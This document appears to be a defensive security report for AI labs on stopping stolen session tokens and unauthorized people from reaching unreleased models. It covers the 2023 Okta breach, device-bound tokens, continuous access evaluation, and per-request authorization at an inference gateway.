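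Google tests new rules before enforcing them. Its dashboards show how many people a rule would affect over 30 days, and engineers can try a change on a small part of the fleet first. Google also keeps artificial device records with known correct results, so an unexpected result reveals a fault in the evaluation system. It recommends an alarm for when too many devices gain or lose trust at once. A sudden rise in trusted devices deserves as much attention as a fall, since a broken rule may be letting unsafe laptops through.

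Some laptops will need exceptions, for instance because a researcher has to test software on an old operating system. When Google moved services to BeyondCorp, it gave each exception an owner and an expiry date that its systems enforced. King and colleagues argue that if someone keeps renewing an exception, the company should redesign the control or reconsider whether the control is necessary. At a lab, an exception for an old test machine shouldn't include access to unreleased models unless the work requires it.

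The lab must also decide what to do if the device inventory fails. It could keep email and internal chat open to recognized devices, so that staff can coordinate repairs, while refusing access to unreleased models until the checks work again. Google prepared for such a failure by letting a very small group of maintainers replay a log of inventory changes and restore the last known good state. Maintainers doing this at the lab would need a way in that doesn't depend on the broken system, and the lab should protect that access as carefully as its emergency accounts.

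## Protecting the session after sign-in

An attacker who steals an employee's session token after login can use it without the hardware key, because the employee needs the key only to log in.

A device check has the same weakness if the lab runs it only at sign-in. Once the employee's laptop has passed, the thief can use the session from a computer that was never checked.

### How tokens get out

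Session theft typically begins when a user accidentally downloads malware, according to *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026). Infostealers, malware built to collect login data, copy the browser's cookies and send them to the attacker. Once sophisticated malware can read the files and memory where the browser keeps its cookies, no software on that machine can reliably stop it from copying them.

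Criminals sell the stolen data in bulk and give some away as advertising. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* (2026) analyses one free batch from August 2026, with data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. The batch contained 561 login tokens for Anthropic's services, 164 of which had not reached their expiry date. It also contained 9,829 for Google's, 9,213 of which had not reached theirs. Some of these unexpired tokens may no longer have worked, because a service can cancel a token early, and the analysis doesn't link any of them to a lab's staff. But a researcher who installs a malicious program on a work laptop could have her token stolen in the same way.

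Anthropic signed some Claude customers out after infostealer malware copied their sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*. It warned them that signing them out ended the stolen sessions but did not remove the malware. Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* explains that stolen cookies keep working even after antivirus software removes the malware. A lab that finds an infostealer on a laptop should cancel the employee's sessions at once and let her sign in again only from a clean machine.

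Relay phishing captures a token during login, though a hardware key prevents this if the account accepts no weaker sign-in method. An employee can also take her own token. *Protecting Auth Tokens* (2023), a post by a Microsoft product manager who worked on the Edge browser, describes a rogue employee who copies a token from a closely monitored work computer and uses it on an unmonitored one.

Tokens also end up in files that people create for ordinary reasons. A poorly configured server may log every request in full, including the cookies. A HAR file, which records a browser's traffic with a website, can also contain live session tokens. Okta's support staff routinely asked customers for HAR files for troubleshooting, and in 2023 an attacker got into the system that stored them.

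### The Okta support breach of 2023

An attacker had access to Okta's customer support system from 28 September to 17 October, according to the company's account of the cause, *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023). The attacker accessed files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1% of the total, and used session tokens from some of those files to hijack sessions at five of the customers.

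The attacker got in with the password of an Okta service account that could view and update support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a company laptop, and the service account's password was saved to that profile's Google account. Okta thinks the attacker most likely compromised the employee's Google account or personal device. Okta has since blocked personal Google profiles in Chrome on its laptops, and a lab should do the same.

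Customers noticed the attack before Okta did. 1Password, which makes a password manager, reported suspicious activity on 29 September. One of its employees had received an unexpected email about a report listing Okta administrators, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Five lessons learned from Okta's support site breach*. Okta at first suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. Its investigators searched the logs for people who had opened files through support cases, but the attacker had gone directly to the system's Files tab, which produced a different kind of log entry. They found the downloads only after another customer, the security company BeyondTrust, gave them a suspicious IP address on 13 October.

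A lab can avoid this kind of loss with little effort. Staff who record a browser session for a vendor should remove cookies and tokens from the file, as Bradbury recommends in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*. They should also log out before sending it, so that any token they missed no longer works. Logging out helps only if it cancels the session on the server as well as deleting the browser's cookie.

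### The hijacked sessions at BeyondTrust and Cloudflare

On 2 October, an Okta support agent asked a BeyondTrust administrator for a HAR file. Within 30 minutes of the upload, the attacker was using a session cookie from the file from an address in Malaysia. The administrator's account had FIDO2 protection, but the cookie came from a session that had already passed that check.

BeyondTrust (2023) reports that its policies stopped the attacker's first attempts. The attacker couldn't open Okta's admin console because BeyondTrust allowed access only from managed devices running Okta's sign-in app. When the attacker tried the main dashboard, Okta treated the attempt as a new sign-in and issued another challenge. But the same cookie worked for Okta's API, which had a looser policy. The attacker used the API to create an account called svc_network_backup, a name that resembled those of BeyondTrust's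 real service accounts. BeyondTrust disabled the account before anyone could use it.

A lab could have the same gap if its chat page requires a managed laptop but its gateway accepts the page's cookie from anywhere. Someone who stole the cookie could then skip the page and use the gateway directly. The hardware key was still useful at BeyondTrust because it let investigators quickly rule out relay phishing and look for another explanation.

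Cloudflare had required hardware keys for every application since before the 2022 phishing attack, but an attacker still entered its Okta environment on 18 October 2023. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, report that the attacker took a token from a support ticket created by a Cloudflare employee and used it to get in through an open session with administrator rights. The attacker compromised two employee accounts in Okta, though Cloudflare doesn't explain how the attacker reached the second. Cloudflare detected the attack more than 24 hours before Okta's warning and contained it before the attacker reached customer data or systems.

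The dates suggest that Okta at first missed Cloudflare's token. On 17 October, Okta disabled the attacker's account and revoked the tokens in every file it knew he had taken, but its logs lacked the final hours of his access. On 19 October, it discovered more stolen files, revoked the tokens in those, and identified Cloudflare as the fifth target. Cloudflare's token had still worked on 18 October, after the attacker lost access to the system he stole it from.

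### Shorter sessions

The simplest defence is to make tokens expire sooner. Suppose a thief steals a token at a random moment in its life and sends two prompts a second until it expires.

| Life of the token | Average time left | Prompts the thief can send |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 43,200 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 3,600 |

A thief who captures a session token immediately after login can use it for its full lifetime, twice the average for a token captured at a random time. A short limit works best against slow thieves. If someone takes 30 minutes to find a token in a stolen file and try it, about 4% of 12-hour tokens will have expired by then, compared with half of one-hour tokens. Criminals who buy stolen cookies days later would get almost no usable sessions.

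A session's time limit has to run from sign-in. If every request extends the session, a thief can keep a stolen one alive by sending prompts. Idle timeouts reset with each request, so they mainly protect sessions that nobody is using. Winterford's *Protecting Administrative Sessions in Okta* reports that after the 2023 breach, Okta set defaults of 12 hours in total and 15 minutes idle for its administrator applications. More than 95% of its workforce customers kept these defaults.

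A thief who steals a refresh token can get around the short lifetime of access tokens. A refresh token is a longer-lived credential that a program or web page exchanges for new access tokens without the employee logging in again. Most of the signed tokens in Okta's August sample lasted between a few minutes and an hour, but they had been obtained with longer-lived refresh tokens, which malware can also steal. If the refresh token lasts 12 hours, the thief can again send an average of 43,200 prompts, even if each access token lasts only an hour.

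The identity provider's own cookie can open a new chat session whenever the old one expires, unless the chat page requires a fresh sign-in. Some services replace the refresh token at every use and treat a second use of an old one as a sign of theft. This is worthwhile, but it detects theft only after both the thief and the employee have tried to use the same token.

A real one-hour limit would require employees to log in about eight times in a working day. That is probably too many for email, but it may be reasonable for the most restricted models, which few people use all day.

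### Fresh key touches for sensitive actions

A lab can also let the session continue but require a new touch of the hardware key before certain actions. Okta's version, Protected Actions, makes administrators authenticate again before they change critical settings, such as connecting another identity provider or resetting all of an administrator's sign-in methods. A thief with only a stolen session cookie can't pass this check from his own computer.

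At a lab, good candidates are creating an API key, adding a sign-in method, exporting chat histories and opening a restricted model for the first time that day. Creating an API key should come first, because the key can outlast the session in which it was created.

Key touches can't protect ordinary prompts. A researcher may send 200 prompts a day, and if she had to touch her key for each one, she would soon do it without looking at the screen. The lab must also enforce any key-touch requirement on the server that carries out the action. At BeyondTrust, the attacker faced a new authentication challenge on the dashboard and got around it by using the API.

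### Binding to a network location

Okta's main technical remedy for stolen administrator sessions was to link each session to a network. Every large network on the internet, such as an internet provider's, has an autonomous system number (ASN). Okta records the ASN when an administrator signs in and ends the session if a later web or API request comes from a network with a different ASN. Customers can choose a stricter version that requires the IP address to stay the same. More than 9,000 organizations adopted the ASN check within three months of its release, and Okta then turned it on by default for all workforce customers.

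The check would probably have stopped the attacker at BeyondTrust, who was connecting from Malaysia, and it would have applied to the API requests that BeyondTrust's policy didn't cover. An attacker who knows about the check may be able to get around it by renting a proxy in the right network, because a large internet provider has many customers under one ASN. Okta found that many of the tools criminals use to replay stolen sessions have proxy settings. An exact IP address is harder to match, although everyone on a hotel's Wi-Fi may share one.

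An employee who carries her laptop from the office to a coffee shop also changes networks, so she looks much like a thief who has copied her cookie. Okta's *Re-authentication prompt after enabling the bind admin session to ASN* describes another false alarm, in which Okta prompts an administrator to sign in again because a VPN and a security program on the same laptop each assign a different ASN.

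A lab could avoid most false alarms by routing all staff traffic to the gateway through its own internet addresses and rejecting tokens from anywhere else. A token copied to an outside computer would then fail, but one copied to another machine on the lab's network would still work. An auditor should also check when the rule applies, because a common Okta configuration evaluates IP restrictions at each login attempt and may miss a change of address during the session.

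### Binding to a device key

The strongest defence is a bound token, which works only if the employee's laptop proves it holds a private key. If a security chip holds the key, a thief who copies the token can't also copy the key. Labs can bind tokens with mutual TLS, DPoP or Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), which differ mainly in how often the laptop proves it has the key.

| Method | When the laptop proves it has the key | Support in late 2026 | Best use at a lab |
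|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | When it opens a connection | Major desktop browsers and most programming tools | Managed laptops and servers |
| DPoP | With every request | Any program whose developers add it, with no browser feature needed | Command-line tools and scripts |
| DBSC | Every few minutes | Chrome on Windows and Mac | The internal chat page |

### Mutual TLS

TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Normally only the server proves its identity, but with mutual TLS the laptop does too:

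1. The laptop connects to the gateway, which presents its own certificate and asks for the laptop's.
2. The laptop sends its device certificate and uses the matching private key to sign the messages exchanged so far.
3. The gateway verifies the signature and certificate, and the connection opens.
4. When the server issues a token, it records the certificate's fingerprint. It then accepts the token only over connections that use the same certificate.

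A lab could easily leave out the fourth step, but any company laptop could then use any employee's token. An attacker who controlled one laptop could use tokens stolen from any of the others.

A lab that already issues device certificates has much of what it needs for mutual TLS. *Protecting Auth Tokens* favours this method but acknowledges that client certificates have had shortcomings, some of which browsers fixed only recently. Managing certificates is a serious obstacle for a public website, whose users would have to install them, but an employer can install them automatically. Security products that decrypt and inspect staff traffic cause more trouble because they break the direct connection between the laptop and the gateway, so the lab would have to exempt traffic to the gateway from inspection.

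### DPoP

DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, moves the proof into the request itself:

1. The program creates a pair of keys, ideally in the laptop's security chip.
2. When it asks for an access token, it sends the public key with a signed proof. The server that issues the token puts a fingerprint of the key in it.
3. For each later request, the program signs a short statement that includes the request's web address and type, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
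4. The gateway checks that the right key signed the statement, that the details match the request, that the statement is recent, and that nobody has used the identifier before.

With DPoP, a thief would need a new signature for every prompt. *Token Binding*, a short online guide, recommends DPoP for high-value APIs, such as those that handle money or health data, but calls it premature for most business software. An API that serves an unreleased model is high-value.

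Because DPoP doesn't depend on the browser, it suits the scripts and command-line tools that researchers use. *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Vercel, a cloud platform for websites, is working on DPoP support for its own command-line tool. DPoP is less secure in an ordinary web page, which generally can't create its keys in a security chip, so malware may be able to copy the key along with the token.

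### Device Bound Session Credentials

DBSC lets a website keep using ordinary cookies but makes them expire very quickly. Helme (2026), in *Device Bound Session Credentials making stolen cookies useless*, describes the process:

1. After the employee signs in, the website sends her browser a challenge and an address for registration.
2. The browser creates a pair of keys in the laptop's security chip, signs the challenge and returns the public key.
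3. The website verifies the signature, stores the public key and issues a cookie that lasts about three to five minutes.
4. Before the cookie expires, the browser signs another challenge and receives a new one. The employee doesn't notice.

A stolen cookie is still a bearer token until it expires. With a five-minute cookie, the thief in the earlier example would have an average of two and a half minutes, enough for 300 prompts. The website has to require the short-lived cookie on every request. If it also accepts an older, long-lived cookie by itself, the thief can bypass DBSC.

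Google has seen a "significant reduction" in session theft among sessions protected by DBSC, according to Ackerman and colleagues. This is encouraging, but Google developed DBSC and hasn't said how large the reduction was.

Chrome 145 brought DBSC to Windows in early 2026, and Chrome 147 began a gradual rollout on Macs. In November, Vercel's chief technology officer said only Chrome on those two systems supported it. Vercel was working on a substitute for other browsers but acknowledged it would be less secure. Microsoft also has a system for binding tokens. *Week in brief* (2026), a digest of changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists an August update that added browser support in preview, but only for selected applications that access Microsoft's Azure management service. That probably doesn't include a lab's own chat page.

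Google Workspace's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announces that DBSC is on by default for Workspace users in Chrome on Windows. A lab whose staff sign in through Google may benefit, but the chat page must add DBSC separately to protect its own cookie.

If the browser doesn't support DBSC, the website normally falls back to an ordinary cookie without telling the user. In *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, Helme found that his Mac was in a control group for Google's rollout. Chrome received the website's offer of a bound session but failed to create the key and displayed no warning.

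Report URI, a website that monitors other sites for security problems, took just under four months to introduce DBSC and has offered it at every login since 1 September 2026. Later that month, only 67.7% of active sessions were using it, according to Helme's *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (2026). Report URI's users are mostly developers and security professionals, so other public sites may see a different share. A lab can achieve a higher share because it chooses its employees' browsers. It could require a supported version of Chrome and block unbound sessions from accessing unreleased models.

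Single sign-on creates another gap because, as W3C's draft standard *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025) explains, most identity providers don't ask for a password if the user is already logged in. Malware with brief access to the laptop could therefore open a new session at the chat page and register a key that the attacker controls. The draft's solution is to make the chat page use the same key as the identity provider's session, but Google was still developing this in April 2026. Until it is widely available, a lab could require a hardware key touch whenever someone starts a new session at the chat page.

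### Why Token Binding failed

An earlier standard called Token Binding had much the same aim. It linked cookies to a secret key on the user's device and to the browser's encrypted connection to the server. Its developers finished it in 2018, just as Google was removing it from Chrome, where it had never been on by default.

*Intent to Remove* (Harper, 2018) gives Google's main reasons for removing Token Binding from Chrome: little perceived security benefit, a heavy maintenance burden and the risk of breaking websites. Fewer than 0.01% of secure web requests in Chrome had tried to use it. An engineer at Ping Identity, which makes sign-in software, objected that this number meant little because users had to find and turn on a hidden setting. Harper agreed that it was a poor measure but replied that very few outside companies had asked for the feature.

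Google also didn't think Chrome should have to defend against malware on the user's computer, which ruled out one of the best reasons for binding tokens. Chrome's version wouldn't have helped much against malware anyway, because it kept the secret key in an ordinary file next to the cookies. Moving the key to a security chip would have fixed this, but some chips were so slow that pages could take dozens of seconds to load.

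Microsoft brought Token Binding back in Edge, keeping the keys in a protected part of Windows and enabling it only for websites that administrators specified. It still required support from each web server and didn't work with products that decrypt and inspect traffic, which are common in the highly regulated companies that wanted it most. Microsoft decided to remove it starting with Edge 130.

DBSC avoids several of these problems. The browser uses the security chip only at registration and every few minutes afterwards, so a slow chip causes less delay, and the cookies don't depend on a particular connection. But as of February 2026, neither Firefox nor Safari had taken a public position on DBSC, according to Chrome's notice that it planned to release the feature (*Intent to Ship*, Chromestatus, 2026). Reviewers at W3C, the web standards body, also preferred a simpler, lower-level design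 that would be easier to change later. Chrome's developers replied that their version was easier for websites to adopt. Narrow browser support matters less to a lab than to a public website, but the lab would depend on Google's continued interest in DBSC.

### Ending a live session

A lab may learn that a laptop is infected while its user is still logged in. Under continuous access evaluation, the lab rechecks a session when something changes, without waiting for the session to expire. This requires the system that detects the problem to alert the application.

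Applications that rely on SSO traditionally had no standard way to receive news of changes to a user's session or account after login. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three standards for this. The Shared Signals Framework covers how systems send each other security messages, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to sessions, and a third standard covers changes to accounts. Companies including Apple, IBM and Okta have adopted them.

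Suppose security software finds an infostealer on a researcher's laptop:

1. The software, or the system that manages the laptop, tells the identity provider that the device is unsafe.
2. The identity provider ends her SSO session, so a thief can't use it to open new applications.
3. It sends the chat page a "session revoked" message, one of the event types that Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID CAEP 1.0*, define.
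4. The chat page cancels her session, and the gateway rejects her next prompt.

The sender can push the message immediately, or the receiver can check for new messages at intervals. If the chat page checks once a minute, a thief sending two prompts a second could get up to 120 more answers. The gateway should also stop any long task already running in the cancelled session, since an AI agent could otherwise keep working for the thief.

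Signed access tokens can cause a longer delay. They let a gateway verify a user's permissions quickly, without consulting a central database, but the gateway may keep accepting a token after the identity provider has cancelled the session. With a one-hour token, the thief could send as many as 7,200 more prompts. A lab can avoid this by having the gateway check a list of cancelled sessions, or reduce the delay by issuing tokens that last only a few minutes.

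Detecting an attack can take much longer than notifying other applications about it. In Okta's 2023 breach, 18 days passed between 1Password's report and Okta's decision to disable the attacker's account, so faster messages between applications wouldn't have helped much. BeyondTrust looks for sessions that appear in a location without a login there, which is better than waiting for an employee to notice something odd.

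Products from different companies also have to interpret the messages the same way. Companies first tested the finished standards together in October 2025, according to OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025). A profile meant to make CAEP products work together was still unfinished in September 2026, when the working group decided to revise it and restart the review, according to OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). A lab should therefore test the whole chain with its own identity provider and gateway before relying on it.

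The response should depend on the signal. If the laptop has only changed networks, the lab could ask the employee to touch their hardware key. If the laptop has an infostealer, the lab should end every session immediately, because the malware could use any session that touching the key restored.

### Malware that uses the session in place

Malware on the employee's laptop can still use her session there, even if the token is bound to the device. It can open a hidden browser window, send prompts and pass the answers to the attacker, while the security chip signs every challenge as usual. The W3C draft states that DBSC cannot prevent this attack. It also warns that malware present at registration may be able to bind the session to a key that the attacker controls permanently.

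A rogue browser extension may be able to do something similar, since extensions can often read and change the pages an employee visits. A lab should allow only approved extensions in any browser that can open an unreleased model.

Binding still makes the attacker's work harder. He has to keep the malware running on a computer that the lab monitors, which gives posture checks and security software more time to detect it, and he loses access when the employee shuts the laptop down. If the session was bound before the infection and he hasn't created other credentials, removing the malware ends his access within minutes, whereas an ordinary stolen cookie would keep working on his own computer.

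## Authorizing each request at the gateway

Malware on an employee's laptop can send prompts through her session, using the right device key and a recent sign-in. The lab can then only decide whether to answer each prompt. If the inference gateway authorizes each prompt separately, it can limit what an employee or an intruder can do with a valid login.

### Google's access proxy

Google put a single service, the access proxy, in front of its internal web applications. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) explains that the alternative, connecting every application to the system that rates devices, would have slowed product launches. Employees could reach internal web services only through the proxy, so every team had to move its service behind it.

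The proxy gets its decisions from a separate service, the Access Control Engine. According to Osborn and colleagues, the engine allows or denies each request based on the access policy, the device's trust tier, the resource and the user's current credentials. Google's other gateways, such as those for remote command lines, use the same engine, so they all apply the same rules.

NIST's guide to zero trust, SP 800-207, came out four years later and has more general names for these parts. Rose and colleagues separate the decision from its enforcement:

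| NIST's name | Job | Nearest equivalent at Google | Possible equivalent at a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | Decides whether to allow access | Access Control Engine | Policy service |
| Policy administrator | Orders the connection opened or closed | No separate part with this name | Policy service |
| Policy enforcement point | Sits in the path and carries out the decision | Access proxy | Inference gateway |

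NIST allows one service to act as both engine and administrator. At Google, a request for an internal web page goes through six steps:

1. The employee's browser connects to the proxy, and her laptop's certificate identifies the device.
2. The proxy verifies who she is with the identity provider.
3. The proxy asks the Access Control Engine whether to allow the request.
4. If the answer is yes, the proxy removes her credential from the request and adds other facts, such as the device's trust level. It forwards the request over an encrypted connection on which the proxy and the application prove their identities to each other.
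5. The application makes finer decisions, such as whether she may change a particular record.
6. The proxy logs the user, the device, the result and the details needed to reconstruct the decision.

Because the proxy removes the credential, a compromised application can't replay it to access other applications. Applications can also trust the facts the proxy adds, since nobody can impersonate the proxy.

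A lab's chat page needs one more safeguard because its server sits between the employee and the gateway and forwards her name. The proxy could add a signed statement of her identity, valid for about a minute, and the gateway could verify the signature itself. A thief with only the chat server's credential then couldn't send prompts in employees' names.

The inference gateway has to read the body of each request and make a second authorization decision after a proxy like Google's has made the first. Google's service-specific rules depend on the web address, and Cittadini and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy would need changes to handle differences that appear only in the body. Many model APIs use one address for all models and put the model's name in the body. The proxy could check that an employee may use such an API, but it couldn't distinguish a request for a public model from a request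 for a restricted one.

Google doesn't run everything through the proxy. Remote desktop software is so sensitive to delay that the proxy authorizes only the start of each session. A lab might accidentally do the same if its chat page keeps one connection open for hours, so the gateway should apply the policy to each prompt instead of each connection.

### An example policy

Google has global rules, which affect every service, and service-specific rules. A global rule might stop low-tier devices from submitting source code, while a service-specific rule might let a group of vendors use one application. The engine checks the rules in order and applies the first one that matches.

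The example below uses the same approach for an invented restricted model called Heron. The limits are illustrative.

1. Refuse if the lab has disabled the user's account or cancelled her session.
2. Refuse if she isn't in the group of restricted-model users.
3. Refuse if she isn't a current member of a project approved for Heron.
4. Refuse if her device isn't in the hardened tier.
5. Refuse if she has already sent Heron 60 prompts in the past hour or 300 in the past 24 hours.
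6. Ask for a key touch if her last one was more than 60 minutes ago.
7. Otherwise, allow the request.

If the gateway can't obtain a fact that a rule needs, it refuses the request. It logs every decision along with the number of the rule that produced it.

Here are four requests from two researchers, both in the right group:

| Request | Project | Device | Prompts in past hour | Last key touch | Result |
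|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, 10:00 | Heron safety tests | Hardened | 12 | 20 minutes ago | Allowed (rule 7) |
| Maya, 10:30 | Heron safety tests | Managed | 15 | 5 minutes ago | Refused (rule 4) |
| Tom, 11:00 | None since Friday | Hardened | 0 | 10 minutes ago | Refused (rule 3) |
| Maya, 14:00 | Heron safety tests | Hardened | 4 | 95 minutes ago | Key touch (rule 6) |

At 10:30 Maya has switched to another laptop. It belongs to the lab and is fully patched, but it's only in the managed tier, so the gateway refuses her request. The refusal message should tell her to go back to the hardened laptop. The gateway also refuses Tom, because his project ended on Friday. Nobody has removed him from the group, so a policy that checked only group membership would have let him in. At 14:00 Maya touches her hardware key, and the gateway runs the whole policy again because her laptop could have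 dropped a tier while she was looking for the key.

The order of the rules matters. If rule 6 came before rule 4, the gateway might prompt Maya to touch her key on the wrong laptop and then refuse her. Putting a broad rule such as "allow all researchers" near the top would be much worse, because the engine would stop there and never check the device. Cittadini and colleagues acknowledge that one rule can prevent a later one from being checked, but found that Google's security team could reason about ordered rules fairly easily.

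A lab can also test every case of a policy this small. Six yes-or-no conditions have 64 possible combinations (2^6). One should lead to an answer from Heron, one to a key touch, and the other 62 to a refusal.

Rule 5 limits the damage from a thief who gets past the other rules. With a stolen 12-hour session, he could send at most 300 prompts instead of an average of 43,200. The gateway should count prompts per person, across all of that person's laptops and API keys. If it counted them per key, a thief could get a new allowance by creating another key. A researcher who wants to run ten thousand test questions overnight would need separate approval for a higher limit.

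The lab must also decide who can edit the policy. Google let application owners write their own rules, while a central team ran the system that tested and gradually released them. A lab could let project leads manage their member lists and leave the rules to the security team. But adding a name to a list grants access, so someone who took over a project lead's account could add an accomplice. A second person should approve every addition, while removals should take effect immediately.

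Global rules also help in emergencies. When plugins bundled with Chrome had an exploitable flaw, Google added a high-priority rule that sent anyone with an outdated version to a page of update instructions. The rule took effect across the company within 30 minutes. A lab could prepare similar rules to block a vulnerable browser or close a model to everyone.

### Model names and model lists

The gateway uses a model's name or address to route a prompt, but knowing either doesn't show that the sender has permission. A team that leaves a test model unprotected because only a few colleagues know its name risks someone else finding it. The people who used Mythos Preview without authorization in April 2026 reportedly guessed where it was.

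Model names are often easy to guess because they follow patterns. If a lab combines 200 code names with four model sizes and three version numbers, there are 2,400 possible names, and a thief trying two a second would get through them all in 20 minutes. The lab could use a long random name instead, but employees would still copy it into scripts, shared notebooks and error reports. If it leaked, the lab couldn't cancel it for one person without changing it for everyone.

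The gateway should also limit which models each user can see. Rose and colleagues apply least privilege to visibility as well as access. When Maya opens the model menu, the gateway should run the group and project rules and leave out any model she isn't allowed to use. If Tom types "Heron" anyway, he should get the same error as for a name that doesn't exist. Otherwise, someone who broke into his account could use the error messages to find out which models the lab has.

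Usage dashboards, price lists and internal documentation can reveal the same names. Hiding Heron from the menu does little to keep its name secret if a page open to all staff lists its costs.

If models are hidden, a researcher can't request access to one she has never heard of. The lab could list approved projects without naming their models, and let staff apply to join them. If someone is in the right project but on the wrong laptop, the menu should show the model and explain why she can't open it.

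### Paths around the gateway

The gateway protects a model only if every prompt passes through it. NIST calls the area behind an enforcement point the implicit trust zone, because the point can't apply further checks there, and recommends making the zone as small as possible. If Heron's servers accept requests from any computer on the research network, that whole network is the trust zone, and anyone on it can use Heron without a policy check.

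Such paths can arise in ordinary ways. An engineer may open a direct connection to find out why answers are slow and forget to close it. An evaluation team may run its own copy of the model because the gateway's limits are too low, or an old gateway may keep running after its replacement is ready. Approved routes can have gaps too. Anthropic found that its biological filters had failed to run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months.

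To close these paths, the lab should make the model servers accept connections only from the gateway, which proves its identity through mutual TLS. Network rules should block all other connections, but they aren't enough alone, because an attacker may control another machine at a permitted address. A team that needs unusual access should get its own policy at the gateway, so that it has no good reason to build another route.

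An auditor can look for hidden paths to Heron by listing every running program that has loaded its weights and comparing that list with the gateway's list of servers. The auditor can also try connecting to each server from an ordinary staff laptop and from a machine on the research network. Any answer that didn't go through the gateway is a serious finding.

Comparing the gateway's logs with the servers' counts can reveal paths around the gateway that nobody thought to test. Suppose Heron's servers answered 602,400 requests in a day but the gateway forwarded only 600,000. Some of the other 2,400 may be automatic health checks, which the lab should label so that it can subtract them. The rest reached the servers by another path. The comparison won't catch a copy of the model that runs on an unknown server, so the auditor needs the inventory as well.

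Before moving employees off its privileged network, Google sorted records of internal traffic by service and simulated its proposed policy on those records. Osborn and colleagues report that this analysis revealed services that Google had supposedly shut down but that were still running with no clear purpose.

### Decision load and caching

Making a policy decision for every prompt from human users puts a small load on the gateway. If 3,000 staff each send 200 prompts in an eight-hour day, the gateway has to make 600,000 decisions in 28,800 seconds, or about 21 a second. Even if the busiest minute had five times the average rate, the gateway would need to make about 104 a second.

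If each employee runs ten agents, and each agent sends one request every ten seconds, the gateway has to make 3,000 decisions a second, 144 times as many as for the staff's own prompts. The gateway can still handle this load if the rules are simple. If each decision took one millisecond of processor time, three cores could keep up, though the lab would want spare capacity.

Looking up the facts for a request is likely to take longer than applying the rules. Google works out each device's trust tier in advance, so its gateways have less to calculate when a request arrives. A lab could prepare group and project membership in the same way, but not the prompt count, last key touch or session state, which change during the day.

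The gateway could also cache its decisions, for example by reusing each "allow" for 60 seconds. An agent that sends a request every ten seconds would then need a new decision only for every sixth request, which would reduce the load from 3,000 decisions a second to 500. Caching would help much less with requests from people, since an employee who sends 200 prompts in eight hours averages one every 144 seconds.

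But a cached decision can remain in use after the permission has been revoked. If the lab cancelled a thief's access just after the gateway had stored an "allow", he could send up to 120 more prompts at two a second. It's better to cache slow-changing facts, such as project membership, and apply the rules to each request. The policy service should also push urgent changes to the gateway immediately. When Google revokes a user's access, it automatically adds her to a special group, and a global rule that is checked early refuses everyone in that group.

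A mistake in the cache can give one user another's access. *Vulnerability Disclosures and Ongoing Hardening* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), by the founders of LiteLLM, describes such a flaw in their widely used open-source gateway for AI models. When a certain sign-in option was on, LiteLLM stored information about each user under the first 20 characters of the user's token. Many tokens begin with the same characters, so an attacker could forge a token that matched another user's entry and take over that user's session. The option was off by default, and LiteLLM now uses a fingerprint of the whole token. A lab that caches decisions should store each one under everything it depended on, including the user, device, project and model.

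### When the policy service fails

The gateway needs a rule for what to do if the policy service stops working. Allowing every request would let anyone who could crash the service use every model. Refusing every request would be safer but could stop most of the lab's work, including that of engineers who use the models to repair software.

Google's proxies reduce this problem by regularly saving local copies of the data they need. The gateway could do the same and keep making decisions during an outage, but its copy would go out of date. An employee dismissed ten minutes into the outage would still appear to have access.

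The lab can therefore set a different maximum data age for each kind of model. For example, the gateway could accept data up to five minutes old for Heron, an hour old for general internal models and a day old for public ones. A 20-minute outage would then interrupt only work on Heron.

The limits on volume also need a fallback for outages that prevent copies of the gateway from sharing their counts. If the limit is 60 prompts an hour and the lab runs four copies, a thief could send 60 prompts an hour through each. During the outage, each copy could allow a quarter of the limit, or 15 prompts an hour.

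Google also built ways to repair the proxy that don't depend on the proxy itself. A lab needs these too, but a repair route bypasses the normal checks, so it should reach only the machines that run the policy service and the gateway, and it shouldn't let anyone connect to the model servers.

### AI judgement in Google's Beyond Zero

Fixed rules can allow a request that doesn't make sense for the user. Suppose Maya usually asks Heron short questions about safety tests, then her account starts sending it requests to find flaws in the lab's own login system. The example policy would still allow those requests.

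Google's Beyond Zero, which Valente and Zalewski set out in May 2026, is designed to decide whether to allow each action on each resource, whether the request comes through a web page, an API or an agent. Fixed rules always enforce a minimum level of security. AI then evaluates the user's job, current work and recent behaviour, and can respond to anything suspicious.

There is little time for reasoning while a user waits, so AI prepares many of the facts in advance, such as how sensitive a document is and which projects a person works on. Quick checks use these facts when the request arrives. Slower analysis looks for patterns across many actions, such as someone opening 500% more files than their peers.

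The system can allow a request, deny it or issue a challenge. To pass a challenge, the user might have to explain why she needs a file, touch her security key, get a manager's approval or take a selfie. If the risk seems greater, the system can impose a containment, which removes some or all of her access. Passing a challenge lifts some containments, but others last until the security team has investigated, perhaps by interviewing the user and her manager.

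BeyondCorp would let the sales agent open a secret strategy document, but Beyond Zero also takes into account that the person behind the agent works only on financial services accounts in the US Northeast, and that normally only the strategy and finance teams open the document. It requires her to confirm that she intended the request and to get approval from the team that owns the document. She fails these challenges, and the system contains her after a slower analysis of her recent activity.

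In another example, an administrator looks up basic facts about a system that any experienced colleague would know, then attempts a rapid series of risky operations. The authorization system prompts for a touch of the hardware key, in case someone else is using the account. This could help protect a lab against an intruder on an employee's own laptop, who passes every device and session check but may not behave like the employee.

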